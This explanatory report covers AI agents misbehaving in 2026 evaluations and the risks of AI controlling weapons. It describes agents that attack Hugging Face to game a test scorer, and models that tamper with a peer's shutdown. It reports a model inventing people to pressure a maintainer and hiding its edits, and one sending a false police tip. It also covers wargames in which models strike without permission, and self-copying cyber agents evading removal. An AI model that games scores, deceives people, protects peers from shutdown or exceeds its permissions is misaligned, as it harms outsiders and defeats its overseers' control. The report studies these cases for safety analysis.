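Other experiments still found problems. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at the University of California gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks that would lead to another AI model being shut down. Nobody told the seven models to protect it, but they sometimes tampered with the shutdown or inflated its score. Several months later, a much larger group of agents helped one another in a setting that was not designed to test cooperation.

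### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private database records and software.

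These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with its filters against cyber misuse switched off.

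Many of the attacking agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents also compromised parts of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, a period the investigation did not cover.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack, when its agents caused an outage on 4 July. The company paused some tests, replaced the affected system and erased the messages that agents had left on it. It restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next evening, the new agents were communicating too, although they had never seen the erased messages.

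### What METR found about motive

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents succeeded, at least in principle. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in a summary that they developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of them therefore attacked a company in the hope of fooling this check, which OpenAI had not included.

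The investigators used AI tools to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Roughly 60 joined mainly to learn about the scorer.

The agents in this attack probably understood that they were breaking their instructions. Their orders restricted them to one specified flaw in one target, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent acknowledged this and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to use an email login found on a hacked system to ask a researcher for access to data, because it considered this social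 engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

The faulty tasks explain why so many agents looked for another route, but not why they took one they described as forbidden. Pursuit of a test score explains more, because training that rewards success can teach a model to keep trying after the permitted methods fail, much as a student who cares only about marks might steal the exam.

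The agents' behavior does not fit a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs and ruin their scores, because the results might help the others. One agent with a large budget left gave up its chance of success after other agents pressed it to. According to METR, an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this loyalty, though the investigators did not examine this explanation.

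This cooperation also made the project last longer than any one agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after the handover would not have stopped its work. The project needed only a task, a written record and a successor willing to continue, even if no agent had a lifelong aim.

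One weakness in the evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, also read most of the transcripts. The investigators relied on copies of it because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also could not run new tests on the internal model. However, the agents' messages to one another fit the finding about the scorer, so that finding does not rest only on the AI reviewers' reports.

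One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. It is stronger evidence than the blackmail scenario, because nobody scripted a scenario that led the agents to Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked them to practise breaking into software, so their choice of method was less surprising than it would have been from an agent booking flights.

### Ten runs out of 122 in Britain

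The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour two weeks later. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%).

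In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. Agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within an hour.

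AISI says that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, and it accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given them internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so that mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

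AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise misunderstood its situation, while one that knew he was real was willing to deceive him. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### What Anthropic disclosed in July

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. The models were supposed to find a secret hidden in a simulated network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

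Three models responded differently when signs appeared that they had left the simulation:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four runs | It recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
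| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The faulty set-up explains much of the models' behavior. Anthropic had told them something false, and a realistic target would not by itself have revealed the error. In July the company said it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly described both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents as cases of models focused on their assigned tests.

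The set-up only partly excuses Mythos 5's behaviour. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' machines began installing the package. A careful person given the same false instructions would probably have stopped to ask.

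In September Anthropic revised its account and identified two recurring alignment problems, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search had found a fourth incident, and that all four came from tests built by the same contractor.

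### A false tip to the police

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were less serious but harder to blame on hacking exercises. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including running commands on outside servers, submitting forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data. Some involved American government sites.

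In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a sighting and sent it to the Philadelphia police as a tip about a homicide. The police system marked it as spam, so it never reached detectives, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model that no longer resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test, but its perfect result there did not make it reliable elsewhere.

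ITmedia's account suggests that the October cases had several causes. Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected a confirmation page first. An unreleased model could not open a practice copy of a government form because of a faulty set-up, so it submitted the form on the real site to finish its task. Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error, and it exploited a weakness to run its calculation on the university's server.

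Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. ITmedia reports that the company suspended internet access in its internal tests while it checked its safeguards and monitoring. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the White House announced that AI companies must now notify affected parties of such incidents.

### Persistence without a private goal

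The agents' pursuit of their assigned tasks explains more of the 2026 incidents than any hidden ambition does. None of these investigations found an agent pursuing an aim from outside its task, and no such aim is needed to explain what happened. The investigations might have missed one, though, because they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and a model hiding an aim might leave it out.

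That is only partly reassuring. The agents at OpenAI sought login details, helpers and ways to conceal their cheating because these seemed useful for passing a test. These instrumental goals arose without a survival instinct or a hatred of people. A persistent agent may behave similarly when given any difficult task, however ordinary.

### What carries over to weapons

The Hugging Face attack partly resembles Colonel Hamilton's withdrawn story about the drone that killed its operator. In both, a system whose permitted route was blocked attacked a target connected with its score. But the drone in Hamilton's story attacked the person who could stop it, while the real agents were trying to get information about a scoring program.

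The tendency to look for another route could carry over to an agent that commands weapons. Suppose it is ordered to destroy a radar, and an officer refuses permission for the strike. An agent like those at OpenAI might ask a different officer, relabel the target or resubmit the request with more favourable evidence. It could defeat the purpose of the refusal in these ways even if it never fired without approval.

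Agents controlling weapons could also make mistakes about what is real, and the consequences would be worse. Armies rehearse against simulated enemies on the same kinds of screens they use in war. An agent that dismissed evidence as Mythos 5 did might mistake a live launcher for part of an exercise.

Testing such an agent would be difficult. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of revealing a behaviour that rare. Testing agents singly would also miss any behaviour that emerges only when hundreds of them communicate, as they might in a large drone force.

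People can also have less time to intervene on a battlefield than on a computer network. AISI ended its runs an hour after the alarm, which was soon enough to prevent serious harm. An armed drone could have flown 100 kilometres in that time. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes judging control by whether people can intervene within the time the mission allows, regardless of what the machine intended.

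Much of the evidence applies less directly to weapons. In the most serious incidents, people had asked the models to practise hacking, often with the usual filters off, and had given them an open-ended set of tools. An agent that could only choose among a few approved drones, behind a lock it could not reach, would have far fewer ways around a refusal. Access controls also worked in July, when the agents lost their access to Hugging Face once the company revoked it.

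The percentages from the experiments do not transfer to military weapons. How often a model cancels an alarm in a story about a trapped executive cannot be used to estimate how often it would fire on the wrong convoy. A military agent would also be allowed to kill some people, so it could not simply be trained to avoid every lethal action. Wargames with language models test decisions about using force more directly, although they too are simulations.

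## What do language models do when a simulation gives them weapons?

Language models that play national leaders in simulations often escalate conflicts, and some use nuclear weapons. The reported rates range from under 2% of decisions in one study to 95% of games in another, partly because the studies count different things.

In most of these simulations, the model has full authority to order an attack, so launching missiles for its state may be a terrible decision, but it isn't disobeying anyone. Loss of control would require disobedience, such as attacking after a person had refused permission. Only one of the main studies directly tests whether a model would do this.

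### Early wargames

In 2023 the US military reportedly began testing how well five language models could plan in a simulated conflict (Stanford HAI, 2024). *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, in which models ran eight invented nations. Their options included negotiating trade agreements, sending messages, launching cyberattacks and using nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences.

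All five of the tested models escalated, even in a neutral scenario. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Fujimoto and Benz describe the violent and nuclear choices as rare statistical outliers, but even one nuclear strike could be catastrophic.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, but hardly on the kind of opponent.

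This comparison is valuable because it includes human players. If a wargame ends in a massacre, the game itself may be the cause, and having people play the same game helps to show whether it is. The two large nuclear studies of 2026 had no human players, and the models in both 2024 studies are several generations old.

### Acting without permission

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, in 14,400 simulations across four scenarios. In each simulation, a single agent controlled a decision that could end in catastrophe, such as whether to launch a nuclear strike. Most of the models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of their runs without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

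The agents had full authority in these runs, so they were allowed to strike. Some nevertheless asked for permission, were refused, and struck anyway. That would worry an officer, even though it is debatable whether the agents disobeyed, because their instructions left the decision to them.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a rule requiring it to have permission. Across 1,000 runs per scenario, it broke the rule between zero and eight times, depending on the condition. Fujimoto and Benz cite the study as evidence that models launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, but this happened in fewer than 1% of the runs that tested it. The study's much larger percentages come from runs in which the agents were free to decide.

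A violation rate of 0.8% would still be far too high for a weapon. An agent that broke the rule independently at that rate would have about a 55% chance of at least one violation in 100 such decisions. The result also comes from one model, now more than two years old, in scenarios meant to expose catastrophic behaviour. It suggests that a clear rule restrains such a model most of the time, and that an army would need a lock the agent cannot open to prevent the remaining violations.

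### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated games in which two language models led opposing nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One state, Alpha, had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other, Beta, had 347 warheads but a much larger army. On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw what the other had announced or done until the turn was over.

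The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but showed the models only the descriptions.

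The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above: at least a warning that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above: "tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above: at least a threat to destroy major cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1000: all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

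All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario that said the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 started the other two wars without choosing to, because the game includes accidents that sometimes turn an order into a more violent one.

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times.

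### What the 95% counts

The widely repeated figure of 95% refers to the 20 of these 21 crisis games in which at least one side reached level 450, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling.

The word "use" is also slightly misleading. The threshold is level 450, a tactical strike on a military target, but every higher level also counts as use, including the threat to destroy cities at 850 and the final warning at 950. A model could therefore be counted as using weapons when it had only made a threat.

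The share of moves at level 450 or above is much smaller. The paper lists 28 that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%. The models were playing the leaders themselves, so none of these moves was a recommendation to a human decision-maker.

A rare choice is more likely to occur at least once in a longer game. If two players each used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of their decisions, independently each time, at least one would do so in about 46% of 16-turn games. By comparison, if both players chose at random from Payne's menu, where six of the 30 actions are at level 450 or above, at least one would reach that level in more than 99.9% of 16-turn games.

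The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models favour nuclear weapons. It is harder to explain by the length of the menu why they never conceded, since a player choosing at random would have done so about a quarter of the time. But the briefings repeatedly warned that backing down would be disastrous, and the side that escalated further gained territory.

### Three turns in a crisis

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini used a scenario called Regime Survival. GPT-5.2 led Alpha. According to its briefing, the enemy was trying to overthrow Alpha's government, and defeat would mean the destruction of Alpha's political system. The game would end after 20 turns. The model was also told that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

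The last three turns went as follows:

1. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so.
2. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat against Beta's forces but launched a full-scale conventional assault instead. Payne describes this as acting passively, which it was only by comparison with the threat.
3. On turn 19, Gemini noted that its opponent often failed to carry out its threats. It predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 announced and ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes.

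GPT-5.2 gave several reasons for the strikes. It was losing territory, the only measure of victory, and had one turn left after this one. It also expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks and thought failing to match them would leave it open to coercion and a coup. It described the strikes as "controlled" and limited them to military targets in the disputed territory.

The accident rule, which gives every nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps, then raised this order by three. The limited strikes became an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, and the game ended. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out nuclear war, but the main text makes clear that the model did not.

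Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The reasons he quotes concern territory and the deadline, which supports a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2's announcement on the last turn also matched its choice, so any deception came a turn earlier.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more when it had a deadline, reaching level 450 in all eight of those games but in only one of its six open-ended games. It won six of the eight games with deadlines and lost all four open-ended games against other models. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, some of which also threatened the state's survival. But one deadline scenario was only a contest for mineral rights, and GPT-5.2 still used a tactical nuclear weapon on its final turn because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

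GPT-5.2 could therefore have seemed restrained and passed a safety test that had no time limit. The opponent also mattered. When Claude played itself, it crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game finished on turn 7, while GPT-5.2 playing itself reached turn 40.

Threats rarely made the opponent back down. After a choice at level 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases. Two governments that each relied on such a model could therefore escalate, more slowly, like two automated forces that answer every attack with a stronger one.

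Claude showed some restraint in the first-strike scenario, where the models were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. It began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Petrov reasoned similarly about the five missiles on his screen. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of the same scenario.

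### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, in which the researchers asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play out whole crises. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts and gave each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the supplier Scale AI.

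In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 recommended a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear force most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

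These rates are well below chance. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choices would have produced a nuclear threat or strike 40% of the time and a strike 20% of the time. But the observed rates are not low in absolute terms, because any recommendation of nuclear use would be serious in a real crisis.

The answers also depended on details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that giving different countries different advice may make strategic sense, and their design cannot show whether it did. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

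The models often changed their answers when an escalation prompt was repeated with its options in a different order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of the disagreement may come from models preferring certain positions in a list.

The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds between two fictional nations and asked them to choose the tenth and last move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The game favored a strike unusually strongly, because only one nation had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately, with no possibility of retaliation.

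None of these studies tested a model released since mid-2026, so newer models may be more or less restrained. It would be unwise to guess which, because even models of similar age differ widely.

### Is a game anything like a real command?

Critics have good reason to doubt that a model would behave in a real headquarters as it does in a game, because it may be responding to signs that nothing is at stake. In one game, Claude justified an attack by noting that "the scenario explicitly states" that the opportunity might not come again, which sounds more like a player following a script than a leader trying to protect a country.

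The Japanese-language study offers stronger evidence for this objection. When its researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet. All nine answered when the researchers framed the same decision as a move in an academic game. In a simulation, a model may therefore choose violence that it would refuse to recommend if asked directly.

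A model that is ruthless only in games would still be dangerous if it could not reliably tell games from real situations. A military planner could present a real decision as an exercise, on purpose or by habit. An agent could also mistake a real situation for an exercise on its own, as Mythos 5 did.

Models may also be imitating the books they were trained on, which include a great deal of Cold War strategy. Payne based his two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha's leader was a young, Harvard-educated president, and Beta's was a dramatic party boss of humble origins. Payne argues that the historical parallel cannot have determined the outcome, because the same profiles produced three very different styles of play. But the models could still have been imitating different parts of the same literature.

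The rules of a game can also push a model towards violence. In Payne's game, the more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. Threats to destroy cities had less effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model that escalated was partly doing what the game rewarded, though it saw only descriptions of the actions, not their scores.

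The best reply is that armies also write prompts, set deadlines and draw up lists of options. Jensen and colleagues defend their fixed options partly by arguing that military planners normally prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare. If adding one sentence about national survival changes a model's advice, the staff officer who writes the briefing has more influence over that advice than the commander may realize. An enemy who could plant a false report in the briefing could also influence the advice.

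An army could use the same sensitivity to make its systems safer. It could tell a model that losing territory is better than using a nuclear weapon, and then test whether the model still escalates as a deadline approaches. None of Payne's briefings included that instruction. Orders that say only to avoid defeat don't specify how much destruction the government would accept, so a model could obey all of them and still have a different goal from the government's.

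The model's job matters more than the average rate of violence across all the studies. Software that proposes options to an officer, as the Pentagon describes Agent Network, is closer to the benchmark's single recommendations than to Payne's heads of state. Payne's games are more relevant to an agent that stays in command throughout a crisis, where its earlier moves shape the situation it faces later. If the software only advises, the benchmark results suggest that an officer could, as a simple precaution, ask for the same recommendation five times with the options in a different order and treat any disagreement as a reason not to rely on the model for that decision.

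## Could an AI with weapons kill everyone, and would it need to be given them?

The worst outcome in Payne's simulated crises was all-out nuclear war, and even that would probably leave many people alive. Evidence that an AI could cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that it could cause extinction. An army's ordinary weapons could not kill everyone, however many of them an AI commanded. To cause extinction, an AI would need something else, such as engineered disease, and would have to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply had died.

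### How RAND tried to describe an extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, without counting the collapse of civilization as success.

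The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not determine whether it could do so with pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99994% of eight billion people to leave only 5,000 survivors. He believes a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach every one of them.

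Changing the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere for people to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers were unsure how AI would help to bring it about. An AI, like a human conspiracy, would have to make that much gas without any government noticing.

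Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of the four would fail, and the team thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. They also considered combined attacks, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. Even without a second attack, survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

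### What 9,745 warheads could do

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the combined power of the usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, or about 14 per warhead.

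An explosion of that average size destroys most buildings within about four kilometres. If none of the blast areas overlapped, 9,745 such explosions would cover about a third of 1% of the world's land. The share of people killed would be much higher, because people crowd into cities, but most farms and villages would be outside the blast areas.

Hunger could kill many more people than the explosions. In the 1980s, scientists warned that a large nuclear war could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The larger war would send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The estimates assume that countries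 stop trading food.

A death toll of five billion would leave more than two billion people alive. Some small mammals survived the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, which climate scientists simulate with about 15 billion tonnes of soot, 100 times as much as they use for a nuclear war. This supports RAND's conclusion that launching every warhead would probably not cause human extinction.

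The estimates of famine are very uncertain. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise high enough to cool the planet than earlier studies had assumed. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. Congress ordered an independent review in 2021. That review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how much soot they would release, and in how people would respond to failed harvests.

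Errors also accumulate when researchers estimate how nuclear explosions would affect harvests. If five stages of the calculation were each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 32. The National Academies did not assess radioactive fallout, and recommended that researchers compare their models systematically. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the National Academies also urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases. That makes sense for planning, but extinction is an extreme case, so the evidence about it may remain limited.

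### Control first, extinction later

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, argues that RAND asked the wrong question because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. If an AI gained control of humanity in a similar way, it could cause extinction later by any method and over any period.

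This criticism exposes a gap in RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional. RAND argued that nobody could heat the planet that much by accident, because they would have to hide the work from other people. But an AI that already controlled the world's governments would not need to hide anything. Its factories could then make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of producing something else.

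The Rotterdam example is less convincing about how an AI would gain control. Germany had troops in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, and Dutch officials continued to run the country under occupation. An AI that destroyed a city would still need people or robots to carry out its orders in every other city.

### Weapons that run out

Most weapons that an army might let an AI command carry ordinary explosives and soon stop working unless people resupply them. A Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 75 a second, so sailors have to reload it after about 20 seconds of shooting. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits a target, and a tank runs out of fuel within a day or two of driving.

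In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident, because it may kill people nearby but can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition or breaks down. They accept that weapons such as nuclear missiles could do far more harm, but argue that physical controls and human overrides can limit the danger.

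The comparison works less well for a large force. An agent commanding thousands of drones could do enormous damage before it ran out of them, though Maas and colleagues concluded that deaths from swarms would probably fall short of a global catastrophe. The agent could continue for longer if it also ordered spare parts and scheduled the lorries. At present, drivers, loaders and mechanics could stop the supplies by refusing to work. That protection will weaken if armies automate those jobs too.

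### Software that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar argue that people who worry about armed robots have overlooked a more dangerous kind of weapon, the military AI cyber agent. Such an agent would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. It would not use ammunition, and it could copy itself.

They also argue that a military agent would probably be given civilian infrastructure as a target from the start, even if it had no misaligned goal. States already use cyber weapons to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the prospect of civilian deaths puts pressure on an enemy. Smaller countries might also build an agent as a "cyber dead hand", a digital counterpart to the Soviet Perimeter system. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

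If its operators lost control, a program on one computer would be as easy to stop as a single tank. But seizing one computer would not stop a program that has copies running in many countries, or one that divides its model between many machines and stores each part more than once. Developers might give a program the ability to copy itself, or the program might discover that copying itself helps it complete its task.

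Suppose there are 1,000 working copies, each makes one more every day, and defenders then remove a fraction d of the total. The number left after n days is

1,000 × (2 × (1 − d))ⁿ.

If the defenders remove 75% of the copies each day, about one is left after ten days. If they remove only 25%, nearly 58,000 are left. The defenders don't have to find every copy at once, but they have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them and keep searching until none are left.

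The formula is too pessimistic for large models, because a copy is useless on a machine that can't run it. Dubber and Lazar concede that dividing a model between distant computers would slow it down and that weak connections would disrupt it, but they think a well-funded state could probably solve these engineering problems within a few years. They also reject the objection that defenders would notice such large transfers of data, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time.

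They answer the objection that autonomous software is too fragile by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to what it found. But a researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread on its first day by activating an off switch in its code, and neither program caused deaths on a large scale. An agent that could rewrite its own methods would be harder to stop, but we can only guess how much harder.

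Dubber and Lazar also apply the word "catastrophic" to events much smaller than extinction. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end. If power and water failed across several countries for months, a similar number could plausibly die, because hospitals, pumps and refrigerated food all depend on electricity. But people lived without electricity for most of history, so some would survive even a very long failure.

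### What has changed since 2025

When Dubber and Lazar published their paper, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with nearly every stage of an attack. The software that would direct the whole operation was the weakest part, but Dubber and Lazar expected it to improve.

AI planning has improved considerably. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face without a person directing them, and the US Army now uses supervised agents to help attack networks. These examples make Dubber and Lazar's forecast about planning look sound, but an attack on one company is still much easier than disabling a country's electricity supply and keeping it off.

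The evidence that AI systems can survive outside their developers' control is weaker. The agents in the 2026 incidents still depended on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. Outside laboratory experiments, there is no well-documented case of a model that spread working copies of itself across the internet and survived attempts to remove them.

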